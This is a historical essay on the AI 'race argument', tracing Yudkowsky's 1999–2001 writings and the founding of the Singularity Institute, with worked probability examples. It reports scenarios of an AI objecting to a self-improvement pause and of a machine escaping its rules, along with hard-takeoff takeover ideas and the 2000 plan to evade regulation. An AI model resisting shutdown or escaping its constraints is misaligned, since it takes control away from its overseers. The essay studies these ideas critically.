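# Building Friendly AI first: how a race argument joined caution to speed

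## The race argument and the people who first made it

The race argument is the claim that because others will build powerful artificial intelligence (AI) anyway, a careful team should try to build it first. It took shape around 2000 on a few internet mailing lists, among people who thought that machines could outthink humans within decades. Its best-known author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was twenty at the start of 2000. He wanted AI soon, and by 2001 he was also warning that a badly made one could wipe out humanity. The organisation he co-founded in 2000, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has since reversed its position and calls for a stop to all AI development until researchers know how to give an AI goals that are safe for people. Founders of some of the largest AI companies later reasoned much as the young Yudkowsky had.

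### Six premises

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky has a typical AI researcher argue that if you stop to work on safety, "other projects that don't care at all about Friendly AI ...". He added that he used to say things like that himself. Friendly AI was his term for an AI whose goals are benevolent and stay so as it improves itself. The argument depends on six separate claims, even though it sounds like common sense.

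1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever we do.
2. The first such system largely decides the future.
3. A careless one would probably be disastrous.
4. A careful team can make its own safe at a bearable safety cost, meaning the extra time and effort that a careless rival does not spend.
5. That team can arrive first.
6. Its joining the race does not make the race much faster or more dangerous.

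Yudkowsky's early texts contain the first five claims in some form, though nobody wrote the list out this way in 2000. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), his near-book-length case for designing an AI's goals with care, contains the fullest version. The sixth claim seems to have come up mainly when opponents raised it.

The conclusion that a careful team should hurry follows only if all six conditions hold. If nobody else would build powerful AI, the careful team would create the only danger by building it, so it should not build it. If the first system settled very little, a careful team could come second and still do good, so speed would matter much less. If carelessly built AI would turn out fine, it would not matter who won. (A person might still want AI quickly for its benefits, but not in order to beat anyone.) A team that cannot make its AI safe would cause the disaster itself by winning,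 and one that needs several extra years to make it safe will probably lose. A team with no real chance of winning only adds another competitor. And if its entry makes the others speed up and cut corners, the harm may outweigh the good it does in the cases where it wins.

A little arithmetic shows how the claims fit together. Grant that someone will build powerful AI and that the first system decides the outcome. Let *c* be the chance that things go well if the careful team stays out. If it joins, it wins with probability *p*, and its AI is then safe with probability *s*. Otherwise a rival wins, and things go well with probability *c′*, which may be lower than *c* because the race is now tighter. Staying out gives a chance of *c*, and joining gives *ps* + (1 − *p*)*c′*. So joining changes the odds by:

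*p*(*s* − *c*) − (1 − *p*)(*c* − *c′*)

The first term is what the team gains by sometimes beating a careless rival, and the second is the damage it does in the races it loses. In an invented example, a team with a 20% chance of winning and a 50% chance of building safely faces rivals whose AI would turn out well 10% of the time. Joining raises the overall odds of a good result from 10% to 18%, or to 14% if the tighter race halves the rivals' odds. But if the rivals had a 40% chance of a good result, falling to 30% under pressure, joining would lower the overall odds from 40% to 34%. The race argument is therefore most persuasive to people with the bleakest view of everyone else in the field, because they think a race can't make the rivals' odds much worse. It also depends on *s*, the team's estimate of its own competence, which the team is badly placed to judge.

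### Why being first seemed to decide everything

The claim that the first system largely decides the future is probably the strangest of the six to a newcomer. The people who built the first aeroplane did not settle the future of flight, but the early writers thought AI was different because of how they expected it to develop.

The argument starts with a seed AI, which is at first less able than a person but can redesign itself to become more intelligent. A 2001 announcement by Yudkowsky's institute described this as AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". (The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, carried the announcement under the title *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*.) In this scenario, programmers write a system that can find and make improvements to its own code. Each improvement makes the system a little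 better at finding others, so the next one comes sooner or is more fundamental. After enough rounds, the programmers have nothing left to contribute.

Such a loop runs away if each gain in intelligence makes the next one easier, and levels off if the remaining improvements get harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding them. Nobody had measured which would happen. Yudkowsky treated the runaway case as close to obvious. "Smart minds build smarter minds," he wrote in a mailing-list exchange, *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?* (2002), and he seemed baffled that his opponent, Eugen Leitl, disagreed. Leitl claimed only that nobody knew, which was the more defensible position on the evidence of 2002.

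Yudkowsky called the explosive case a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* says this takes "days or hours", while a table in the same work gives "weeks or hours" and contrasts it with a slow takeoff of months or years. The faster the takeoff, the more a lead matters. If two projects are six months apart and takeoff lasts three days, the first AI finishes its rise while the second team still has almost six months of work left. In a ten-year takeoff, the same lead is only a twentieth of the total time, and governments and everyone else have time to react. Yudkowsky also expected the winning AI to develop nanotechnology, machinery that builds things at the scale of molecules, as fast as physics allows. The first self-modifying AI to pass the human level would then have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical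 power over our world".

He assumed a hard takeoff for two reasons. He thought it was the most likely course of events, and he thought it was prudent to plan for one, much as a bridge engineer plans for more and heavier trucks than anyone expects. The second reason makes sense for someone designing an AI's goals, because goals that survive a sudden takeoff should survive a gradual one, but it is a poor guide to whether to hurry. A hard takeoff makes second place worthless, so assuming one "to be safe" pushes a team towards speed. Only the first reason, that a hard takeoff really is likely, can support the race argument, and it depended on a theory of self-improvement that no one had tested.

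In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), a statement of what his movement stood for, Yudkowsky called it a mistake to suppose that the first group to develop the technology would go on to control the universe. He thought the forces involved would be so large that differences between groups of humans "wouldn't raise a blip", and that the AI's own goals would decide the outcome. A careful rival's success was therefore as good as one's own, and he excluded from the movement anyone who would count somebody else's success as a failure. At least on paper, this made it a race only against careless developers, unlike an arms race between states, in which each side wants the weapon for itself.

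### The Extropians and the Singularity Institute

Most of this argument took place on or near the Extropians list, a mailing list for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to escape human limits such as ageing. Its members strongly disliked regulation, and they discussed spectacular future machines and, as Yudkowsky put it, "anarchocapitalistic ethics". Yudkowsky traced his own movement back through "transhumanist anarchocapitalism" to libertarian science fiction, though he conceded in the same passage that an intellectual heritage is not an argument. Still, people who already believed that bans fail probably needed little persuading that someone would build AI no matter what anyone did.

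In April 1999 Yudkowsky announced an offshoot mailing list in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999). He wrote that he was starting it because the Extropians talked too little about what to do now, and because none of the people talking had the resources to do anything. The new list would admit people with "time, brains, influence, or money". He added that brains were in oversupply, so he would relax the entry standards for any millionaire with a passing interest.

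The name "Singularitarian" came from the Singularity, which the movement uses to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. An older definition covered anyone who believed that technological progress would bring such an event about. Yudkowsky's *Principles* narrowed it to a person who thinks the event desirable "and who works to that end".

By January 2000 he had drawn up a plan. Its table of contents, posted to the Extropians as *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, already had a chapter on a "Singularity Institute", with entries for nonprofit status and funding. He found a partner in Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur. The two had met on the Extropians list after several years there, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article on the institute that a blog posted as *Yudkowsky* (2005). They founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Sabine Atkins in July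 2000.

Accounts of the institute's original purpose differ. MIRI's history gives the goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI" and dates Yudkowsky's recognition of a problem with the AI's goals to 2000 to 2003. But Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the institute's tax filings gave its mission for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". American nonprofits submit these filings after the year they cover, so the wording may describe the institute's purpose in 2001 better than its purpose in July 2000.

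Yudkowsky's posts from those months mostly support MIRI's account. In May 2000 he published a design document on how to build a seed AI, and in the announcement, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000), he urged readers to tell their friends and to have those friends tell theirs. That September, two months after the founding, he set the design aside to write what he called a small subpaper on Friendly AI. When he circulated it the following spring, with the message *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), it had grown to 740 kilobytes, compared with 360 for the rest of the design. The institute seems to have started with speed as its priority and safety as a supplement, but within a year most of the design was about safety.

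### Speed first or goals first

Two attitudes were present in this small world, and for a while both were present in Yudkowsky.

One attitude was to want the Singularity as soon as possible and not worry about its goals. The charter of the 1999 list is a pure example. Members wanted the Singularity "as fast as possible", and the rules made ethics, and the question of whether a future was desirable at all, off topic. This was less reckless than it looks if one believes, as Yudkowsky recalled in the *Principles* that he once had, that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". On that view, a careless design could not lead to disaster, because any sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it. Delay, however, would mean more deaths, which he put at 150,000 a day worldwide, or about 55 million a year, and expected a superintelligence to end. He also feared that another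 technology would destroy humanity first. The philosopher Max More was still making the argument about deaths when veterans of the list debated online in January 2026, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a sympathetic account by a self-described member of the transhumanist camp.

The other attitude was that somebody had to design the machine's goals before anyone switched it on. By 2004 this was institute policy. The institute told donors in its bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), that the theory of Friendly AI had to be "sufficiently complete before the project can responsibly begin".

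Some critics concluded that people of the second kind should want AI to come later. In the 2002 exchange, Leitl wanted no one to build a self-improving AI at all. He told Yudkowsky that he was free not to build one, and compared the project to pushing a lit stick of dynamite into a pile and hoping that the blast would go the right way. Yudkowsky answered that trying to slow AI down would slow the wrong people. He argued that it would hurt nonprofit and university research before commercial research, commercial research before military research, and liberal democracies before rogue states. By this reasoning, someone who cares about the goals has more reason to hurry than someone who doesn't, because every delay helps somebody careless get ahead.

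He was less convincing on the charge that his own project was "pouring fuel on the fire". He replied that the objection was "inherently bound up with" the idea that humanity could give up AI research altogether. But the objection doesn't depend on that idea, because even if nobody can prevent AI for good, one more project can bring the date forward or frighten the others into skipping precautions. His own conduct raised the same concern. He feared careless builders, yet two years earlier he had posted instructions for a seed AI and asked the internet to pass them on, months before he had written down how to make one safe. No one seems to have built anything dangerous from them, but that was because of luck or the weakness of the design rather than caution.

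Both attitudes also appear in the surviving text of the *Principles*, which Yudkowsky revised in April 2001. He acknowledges there that with Friendly AI "things have gotten a bit more complicated", but keeps the sentence saying that humanity's best chance lies in creating the Singularity "as fast as possible". He may simply have left an old line in, but he didn't need to remove it, because the race argument let him hold both views. Singularitarians who thought any superintelligence would be kind wanted AI soon, and so did those who feared that most would be lethal, provided a careful team built it. They could therefore join the same institute and work toward the same goal despite disagreeing about what the machine was likely to do. It is unclear how much the fear changed what they did.

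## 1999–2000: AI in a race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky wanted to move quickly before he saw AI as a race. In *Sites* (1996), a mailing-list post from when he was seventeen, he announced a web page that offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He mentioned no competitor or deadline, and he still saw nanotechnology as one of the attractions. Ten days later, in *Nanotechnology* (1996), he described its "materialist Utopia aspect" to someone who had praised it in *Fortune* magazine. He recalled in *My Best and Worst Mistake* (2008) that in 1996 he wanted AI to provide a mind that could build nanotechnology.

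Within three years, his reason for building AI was to beat nanotechnology. He explained the switch in *Raised in Technophilia* (2008). In 1997 or 1998, some of his fellow technology enthusiasts were arguing that nanotechnological weapons would be easy to defend against, perhaps with walls of diamond-like material. He replied that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon and that attack had beaten defence since 1945. During that debate he noticed for the first time that intelligent life on Earth might not survive. He then resolved to go "full steam ahead on AI", which he had been planning to do anyway, "but now, with a different reason". The 1996 post supports his memory that the plan came first. He had reached his conclusion before he noticed the danger, so his reasoning from the danger to the conclusion needs careful checking, even though the danger could still be real.

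Yudkowsky's view of the danger changed during 1999. In January he predicted that naive researchers would publish their results and somebody would reduce the Earth to "grey goo", a runaway mass of self-copying machines. By November he had dropped grey goo, because he thought any half-sane designer could prevent it, and instead feared "nanowar", the large-scale military use of nanotechnology. He had been reading histories of the two world wars. *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading* (1999), a post from August, claims that "Technologies with military potential are *always* used." The nuclear arsenal of the Cold War is the obvious counterexample, but he answered that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make war unlikely, and that nanoweapons would lack them.

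### The plan

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity*, which set a deadline of 2010, and preferably 2005, for building a seed AI. He allowed that AI and nanotechnology might both develop more slowly, but thought nobody could count on having until 2020.

He believed that a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget, so he wanted volunteers to develop the core design in the open, as they had developed the Linux operating system. An industry would then grow around it, starting with modest tools that found bugs and made software cheaper to write. By his account, information technology took half of all capital spending in the United States, so companies would have good reason to adopt such tools and pay for better ones. An AI that works on source code is also a step toward one that can rewrite itself, so companies could finance much of the work toward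 the Singularity without believing in it. The institute would pay for the first prototype and the final project. He estimated that getting started would cost about $100,000, and that the institute would need $300,000 available to be sure of lasting three years.

He wrote that Singularitarians should fight attempts to regulate AI, "or evade those regulations if they are successful". He suggested keeping copies of the work offshore so that the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. It should also be able to go underground, with anonymous programmers sending in encrypted code. He thought a complete and enforceable American ban unlikely, and hoped that an obvious readiness to leave might help deter legislators. The race argument holds that a ban fails because somebody else will ignore it, and he was planning to ignore one himself.

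Secrecy also appealed to Yudkowsky. *>H: The next 100 months* (1999) describes the ending he hoped for, in which the institute borrows the world's spare computing power in January 2008, on a day set aside for charity, and tells the press only that it is testing an AI. The AI starts rewriting itself at nine in the morning, and the Singularity has happened by two in the afternoon, with "No time to panic." By the time he wrote the *Plan*, he had given up on running the final program across the internet, partly because it would be a tempting target for regulators and protesters, but he still hoped for "a rapid, quiet Transcendence".

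Yudkowsky was very worried about the end of the world, yet he gave away the design of a seed AI. Publishing it would help a careless rival AI project, but it made sense in a race against nanotechnology, because every extra programmer would bring AI closer, whoever employed them. Yudkowsky did consider whether others might build crippled versions of his AI, and said he wasn't worried. He thought anyone clever enough to do it without his help was clever enough to make their own decisions about the future.

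### Current Rate No Singularity

He set the deadline using a method he called "Current Rate No Singularity", or CRNS. A CRNS date is the year a technology would arrive if work continued at its current pace, nobody intervened, and no other technology on his list arrived first. His date for uploading, or transferring a human mind to a computer, therefore assumes no help from advanced nanotechnology.

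He started his nanotechnology estimate from a 1995 *Wired* article in which Eric Drexler, the field's best-known advocate, predicted that it would arrive in 2015. From this he estimated a 65% chance of arrival between 2007 and 2015 and a 50% chance by 2012. Reports of breakthroughs and large investments then led him to move the 50% date to 2010 or earlier. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040.

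Without intervention, nanotechnology would therefore arrive about ten years before AI. To come first, AI had to arrive in ten years instead of twenty, which he thought was plausible because AI was comparatively easy to invest in and speed up. Uploading was thirty years behind and harder to accelerate, so he thought that race was practically impossible to win. On these estimates, even a Singularitarian who preferred to start from human minds would have to back AI.

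The same figures show why he preferred 2005. With even odds on nanotechnology by 2010, a seed AI finished in 2010 had only an even chance of coming first. Moving his original spread two years earlier to fit the new midpoint puts the chance of nanotechnology arriving before 2005 at roughly one in six, so finishing five years sooner would have cut the risk of losing the race by about two thirds.

He called the numbers his best guesses, and the whole plan depended on the difference between two of them. If nanotechnology had been thirty years away, AI would have arrived first without any hurry. The method also leaves out the help that one technology gives another. An AI industry that made software cheaper for everyone would presumably have made it cheaper for nanotechnologists too, so speeding up AI would also have sped up nanotechnology somewhat. 2010 passed without molecular assemblers, the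 tiny general-purpose factories he had in mind, or a war fought with them.

### What "picky" left out

Appendix A makes the *Plan*'s boldest claim, that humanity was in no position to be "picky, at all" about which sort of Singularity came about. Yudkowsky projected that, if nothing changed, nanoweapons would destroy the world. He thought life as we know it could end in only two ways: people would blow themselves up, or they would invent better minds. Making the second outcome more likely and the first less likely mattered more, he argued, than which kind of better mind people invented. Sabotaging AI in favour of uploading would only make both less likely and nanowar more likely. He admitted that he found it hard to picture the descent into war in any detail.

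The appendix also sets out how to choose between actions. You list the possible futures, multiply the probability of each by its value, add up the results and take the action with the highest total. He gave an example with two actions but did not say what the futures were worth. Let a Singularity be worth 1 and a future with neither event be worth 0. The answer then depends on how bad nanowar is:

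| | Chance of nanowar | Chance of Singularity | Total if nanowar is worth 0 | Total if nanowar is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 30% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Action 2 | 20% | 45% | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Action 1 is better if nanowar is no worse than the absence of a Singularity, but action 2 is better if nanowar is more than half as bad as a Singularity is good. The value of a world with neither event also matters, because the chance of that outcome is 20% under action 1 and 35% under action 2. If such a world is worth more than a third as much as a Singularity, action 2 is better even when nanowar is given a value of 0. Yudkowsky would probably have replied that one event or the other would eventually happen, but in the meantime people would still be alive to work on the problem.

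He said that he never did this arithmetic and that rough orders of magnitude were enough to give clear advice. He added that if small changes in the model change the advice, people should decide some other way. That rule is sensible, but small changes do change the advice in his own example.

A larger problem is that the example doesn't separate good Singularities from bad ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that action 1 is the hasty option and 60% of the Singularities it leads to go well, against 80% for action 2. The chance of a good Singularity is then 30% with action 1 and 36% with action 2. Taking the difference into account can therefore raise the chance of a good Singularity by several percentage points, and ignoring it makes sense only if nearly all Singularities are about equally good. In 1999 he argued that they were.

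### Why he trusted a superintelligence

Yudkowsky (1998) laid out the argument on the Extropians list that December. It starts with no values at all. Either nothing has value, or at least one goal does. If nothing has value, all choices are equal, so that possibility can't affect a decision and we can act as though something matters. Nobody knows what that is, but a superintelligence could find out, and he saw nothing for it to do except what was right. He concluded that we should build one. He assumed that moral questions have "unique, observer-independent answers", much like questions in physics.

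The problem is the step from finding out what is right to doing it. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that he had unknowingly conflated a reason that would move any mind with what humans mean by "right". Because the two are different, a superintelligence could fully understand what people value and still do something else, a possibility the 1998 argument does not cover.

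Other members of the list challenged Yudkowsky's view at the time. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral", a line Yudkowsky quoted in his reply of 6 December 1998. Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent humans were also very wicked, and he saw no reason why this should stop being possible above some threshold of intelligence. Bostrom (1998) wanted the builders to put a moral system into the machine, which Yudkowsky called "exactly the wrong answer". In the summer of 1999 another member, den Otter, described Yudkowsky's approach as "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Yudkowsky answered that he had used almost the same words about trying to slow the Singularity down.

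He did not promise that a moral machine would be kind to people. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999) he wrote that humanity's role "is to become or create our successors". In the *Principles* he considered the possibility that superintelligences would have no use for us and break us up for spare atoms. Perhaps, he thought, they would then be right and we would be wrong, and we would agree if we were intelligent enough to understand the issues. He hoped for something much better, endless growth for every human being, but in *Dreams of Transcendence* (1999) he wanted above all to serve "the ultimate good", whatever that turned out to be.

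The meaning of "picky" here depends on how the *Plan* defines failure, which is an event that destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System and so permanently prevents the Singularity. An AI that killed everyone but survived would not meet that definition. Yudkowsky did write that most Singularitarians wanted to bring as much of humanity along as possible, and that billions of deaths would "probably count as at least a partial failure". Still, readers who cared mainly about people had much more reason to be picky than he did.

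His contingency plan relied on the same trust. If nanotechnology came first, he thought the best response was to have a "brute-force" seed AI ready, a program that would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching far more possibilities on nanotechnological computers. He was willing to run a half-understood mind on the fastest hardware ever built because he expected it to turn out well and feared the alternative more.

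### What replaced the plan

In July 2000, the month the Singularity Institute was founded, Yudkowsky was still warning that things would look much worse if nanotechnology came within five years and nobody had the code for a brute-force AI ready.

The institute later replaced most of the *Plan*'s practical scheme. In a notice at the top of a copy dated April 2001, he called much of the document obsolete. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute no longer intended to develop its AI in the open. Instead, a private research team would build the seed AI in three stages. He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which might make it possible with fewer resources, and he kept the old strategy as a fallback. He did not list safety among his reasons, but a small closed team could at least decide its machine's goals, which a worldwide crowd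 of volunteers and companies could not easily do.

By then Yudkowsky had begun to think about those goals, mainly out of obligation to Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, rather than concern about extinction. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he wrote that in 2000 he was still sure a superintelligence would do what was right, if anything was right. But Atkins would presumably prefer not to die even if life turned out to be meaningless, and Yudkowsky felt it was wrong to take his money for a machine that might ignore that preference. So he began to work out how to give an AI a fallback morality, in case it found none of its own. He thought he was fixing a small flaw in an otherwise sound theory, and did not yet know that the fix would be difficult.

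## 2001: The case for building Friendly AI before careless projects do

The fallback morality that Yudkowsky began for Brian Atkins's sake grew into *Creating Friendly AI*, which the Singularity Institute formally launched on 15 June 2001. By then he no longer relied on a superintelligence to find the right goals on its own. He wrote that a superhuman AI loose on the internet without friendly goals would be "definitely a total loss for humanity". He still wanted AI early, and in the book's policy chapter he kept the conclusion of the *Plan* but replaced much of the reasoning.

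### Choosing the smaller risk

Yudkowsky thought people reason badly about extinction because every risk of it seems equally unacceptable to them. They may reject a plan with a definite 20% risk of extinction in favor of one with a 95% chance of leading to a 90% risk, because the second plan allegedly has a 5% chance of avoiding all risk. The second plan's total risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, more than four times as high.

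His arithmetic is right, and he meant it as a warning against bans. With his figures, a ban would have to succeed about 78% of the time to be as safe as the careful project, which carried a 20% risk. If a failed ban led to a 50% risk instead of 90%, the ban would need to succeed only 60% of the time. If the failed ban's risk stayed at 90% but the careful project's rose to 50%, 44% would be enough. He made up his numbers as an illustration, but the case for hurrying needs something like them to be true, with a failed ban leaving the world in much more danger than a careful project would.

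Bostrom (2001) had ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven ways in which humanity might suddenly die out. Yudkowsky still wanted AI before nanotechnology, but he had a better argument for the order. He still believed that AI was the safer of the two, but said the order should depend on how much success with one would help with the other, not on which was safer. A Friendly AI could work on defences against nanoweapons and refuse to design the weapons. Safe nanotechnology would do little to make AI safe, and might even make it more dangerous by supplying much faster computers.

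### Why delay was supposed to help the careless

Faster computers are at the centre of the chapter. In March 2001 a single chip performed about a billion operations per second, and the figure doubled every couple of years. Yudkowsky listed five "dynamics" that would decide what this growth did to humanity's chances:

- the intelligence required to create AI, which falls as computing power rises
- the intelligence required to invent a workable theory of Friendliness, which computing power does not change
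- the intelligence required to apply such a theory
- the intelligence required to accept that Friendliness is necessary
- how far differences in researchers' intelligence affect progress, compared with differences in funding and luck

Computing power can make up for poor understanding. A programmer who cannot design a mind may still get one by having a fast machine try enormous numbers of candidate programs. But the programmer would still have to work out what goals the mind should have and how to make them last. Yudkowsky pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a slowly sinking line, far above the human level, and the best projects as peaks below it. The first AI appears when the line reaches the highest peak.

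An example with invented numbers shows why he thought this favoured an early start. Suppose that making an AI Friendly takes an ability of 70 and that the best team has 90. The ability needed to build any AI is 100 today and falls by three points a year. The best team can then build one after a little over three years, and has more than enough ability to make it Friendly. After ten years the ability needed to build an AI drops below 70, so a team could build one without being able to make it Friendly. He concluded that the best time for Friendly AI was "shortly after the first point where AI becomes computationally feasible". Much later, any good hacker might be able to build an AI, and eventually somebody might create one by accident.

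He expected waiting to have two other bad effects. More powerful hardware would make a hard takeoff faster. It might also let one begin while the AI was still fairly stupid, and so less able to understand what its builders wanted.

The weak point in this argument is that more years of work might make Friendliness easier, even though faster chips don't. Yudkowsky was right that delaying research on Friendly AI would not make Friendliness any easier, but people could also delay building AI while they went on studying its goals. Once somebody has worked out a theory, less gifted people can learn it from a textbook. If research lowered the ability needed for Friendliness by three points a year as well, the dangerous teams in the example would never appear.

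Yudkowsky also assumed that people clever enough to build an AI would probably see the need for friendly goals, but his own best example is evidence against this. Around 1980, Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that could revise its own rules. Yudkowsky thought that switching it on had carried a tiny but real risk of a hard takeoff, and he called it disturbing that, as far as he knew, nobody had treated it as a risk at all. Yudkowsky himself is another counterexample, because in 1998 he opposed building a moral system into a superintelligence.

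If money turned out to matter more than brains, he wrote, humanity's safety would depend on how widely AI researchers had accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. That scenario seems closer to what happened than a contest between lone geniuses, since the companies that built the leading systems of the 2020s had enormous budgets.

### A safety cost of one tenth

A careful team that needs twice as long as its rivals will usually lose, but Yudkowsky predicted a much smaller gap. He expected even a project going all out for the Singularity to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, because "there isn't that much to be done". He concluded that any speed advantage for careless projects would be insignificant next to differences in funding and talent.

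If building the AI takes 100 person-years and designing its goals takes another ten, a careful team of 22 people finishes in five years. An equally good team that skips the work on goals finishes about five and a half months earlier, which is more than enough to win if a hard takeoff lasts only days. But he argued that the teams would rarely be equally good. If their finishing dates differ by several years for other reasons, a delay of a few months seldom changes who wins.

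The estimate covered only programming, however, and Yudkowsky acknowledged in the same passage that Friendly AI might require great depth of understanding even compared with building the AI. He didn't estimate how long that understanding would take. The only evidence available in 2001 was his own work, which wasn't encouraging. The small subpaper on Friendly AI had taken him about eight months, most of the working year for the institute's only researcher. In April he told the Extropians that the institute couldn't start on Flare, a programming language that one volunteer had offered to help with, until it had someone to run the project full-time. He had been too busy with Friendly AI to do it himself.

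He later gave up the low estimate. He may have found it easy to believe in 2001 because, as he recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he "didn't emotionally believe in the possibility of failure" even after he acknowledged Friendly AI as a consideration.

The 2001 chapter names one situation in which the estimate fails. If computing power becomes far greater than AI requires, programmers can use directed evolution, which means generating many variants of a program, keeping the ones that do best, and repeating. Yudkowsky thought friendly goals would be harder to produce this way, and that evolution would do the rest of the work so fast that the goals would take up most of the programmers' time. A project that "cheated" by leaving them out would then finish ahead of the others. People could only hope that every competent project took Friendliness seriously, and he thought humanity might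 get through with ten leading projects but not with a hundred.

Going from ten projects to a hundred makes it much more likely that at least one will behave irresponsibly. If each project independently has a 95% chance of behaving responsibly, the chance that all ten do so is about 60%. With a hundred projects it is about 0.6%. For even odds that all hundred behave responsibly, each would need to be more than 99% reliable. Yudkowsky took this as another reason to finish before computing power became plentiful enough for that many projects. It is also a reason to want fewer projects, although the institute was proposing to start another.

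### A pause, but a short one

An AI might become capable of a hard takeoff before its builders had finished designing its goals. Yudkowsky pointed out that the threshold for a takeoff depends on the AI's computing power and its skill at rewriting its own code, neither of which depends on how friendly it is. He therefore wanted what he called a controlled ascent, in which the AI delays the takeoff so that the programmers can catch up.

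For a moderately intelligent AI, he suggested a counter that tracks how many improvements it has made to itself since anyone last checked. At 50,000, its goals require it to stop improving and call the programmers. If it reaches 51,000, they require it to save its state and shut down, and at 51,050 separate code shuts it down regardless. He considered a simple version ordinary programming, and wanted every self-improving system to have one even if nobody meant it to become a general intelligence. A more advanced AI would notice that something had switched off its self-improvement, and might object. It would have to see the pause as part of its own goals, understanding that too much growth without outside guidance might make it unfriendly.

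How long the pause can last depends on the rivals, not on how much work the goals still need. Yudkowsky wrote that a controlled ascent had to be fast enough not to give a careless project a significant advantage, and that a shorter lead called for a faster ascent. A team two years ahead might be able to spend a couple of months on checks, while a team one month ahead would have only days.

Yudkowsky expected commercial projects to be in the most trouble. He recommended that a company with a serious chance of reaching superhuman AI build each structural safeguard one step before it became necessary, and supply the 10% of Friendliness content that did 90% of the job. A nonprofit could do far more, and do it further ahead. If a company that had done only the recommended minimum found itself in the middle of a takeoff, a fast ascent might be impossible, and it would have to accept the risks of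 a long one. Yudkowsky expected to be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during any controlled ascent.

### When to launch an imperfect AI

Question 3.3 in the book's FAQ is what happens if something goes wrong despite every precaution. Yudkowsky replied that nothing is perfectly safe, and that trying very hard to build Friendly AI was safer than any alternative, including waiting.

In Question 3.5, he considered whether it would be safer for an uploaded human to become the first superintelligence. Ideally, he answered, the AI would be so obviously trustworthy that people would choose it even if they had a working uploading machine. Its builders could test it in "wisdom tournaments", where a copy has to make the right moral decisions with false information, deliberate bugs and half its mind switched off. But there might not be time for that. In an emergency one might launch a less finished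 AI, provided that the difference in risk between today's version and tomorrow's was small compared with the risk of a planetary catastrophe in the meantime. The catastrophes he had in mind included war with nanotechnology, biological warfare and somebody else's unfriendly AI.

He gave no formula, but the rule can be reconstructed as follows. Let *s* be the chance that the team's own AI turns out well if it launches now. Let *h* be the chance that a rival beats it within the next year, and *c* the chance that the rival's AI turns out well. If the team waits a year, it improves its own chance by some amount *d*, provided nobody beats it. Launching now gives a good outcome with probability *s*. Waiting gives:

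*hc* + (1 − *h*)(*s* + *d*)

Waiting is better when this is greater than *s*, which works out as:

*d* > *h*(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *h*)

The right-hand side is the improvement that a year's work must bring to justify the delay. Some invented cases show how it behaves:

| Own AI turns out well (*s*) | Rival's AI turns out well (*c*) | Chance of being beaten this year (*h*) | Improvement needed to justify waiting |
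|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 10% | 5.6 percentage points |
| 15% | 10% | 10% | 0.56 percentage points |
| 60% | 40% | 10% | 2.2 percentage points |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 21.4 percentage points |

A team that gives its own AI a 60% chance of being Friendly needs ten times as much improvement to justify a year's delay as a team that gives its AI a 15% chance, so the more confident a team is in its design, the more reason it has to hurry. A team that thinks its AI is no better than the rival's should wait for any improvement, because it loses nothing by coming second.

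Overconfidence can therefore lead a team to launch too early. Suppose a team believes that its AI has a 60% chance of turning out well, when the true figure is 15%, and another year of work would add four points. By its own estimate it should launch now, because waiting would have to add more than 5.6 points to be worthwhile. In fact, waiting would raise the chance of a good outcome from 15% to 18.1%. The team is overconfident because it has overlooked problems, which it might have found in the extra year.

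Yudkowsky's verbal rule is slightly worse than the formula because it compares the improvement with the danger of waiting and leaves out how good the AI already is. If *s* is 15% and *h* is 10%, an improvement of one point looks small beside a 10% danger, so following the rule seems to mean launching, while following the formula means waiting. But he also required the AI to compare well with an uploaded human, which might have ruled out an AI this poor.

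In the table, the improvement needed falls by more than half when the rival's chance of a good result rises from 10% to 40%. A careful team can therefore gain time by helping its competitors build more safely. The institute hoped to do this by employing a "Friendship Evangelist", who would not work on its own AI and so could sign other projects' secrecy agreements and advise them on their goal systems. It did not yet have the money for one. Yudkowsky was its only expert, and he could not sign such agreements because he expected to lead its coding.

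### Against regulation and relinquishment

Yudkowsky opposed using regulation to slow down all AI projects, though this might have given careful ones more time. Most of his objections concerned the quality of the rules. He expected legislators to choose whatever sounded most plausible, such as unbreakable commands modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He thought such commands treated the AI as an enemy to restrain, and that a machine that wanted to escape its rules would eventually succeed. He wanted an AI that had no wish to be unfriendly.

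Good rules would also be hard to enforce. He compared them to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, with cleanly separated parts. Programmers who understood the idea would do it anyway, and the others would write code that only looked modular. An inspector could check whether a project used the design features he recommended, but not whether its programmers had been honest with themselves while using them. An official theory would also be harder to improve, because political influence would replace open argument. He preferred informal pressure from people who could judge a project's progress with the help of design features, test problems and performance measures.

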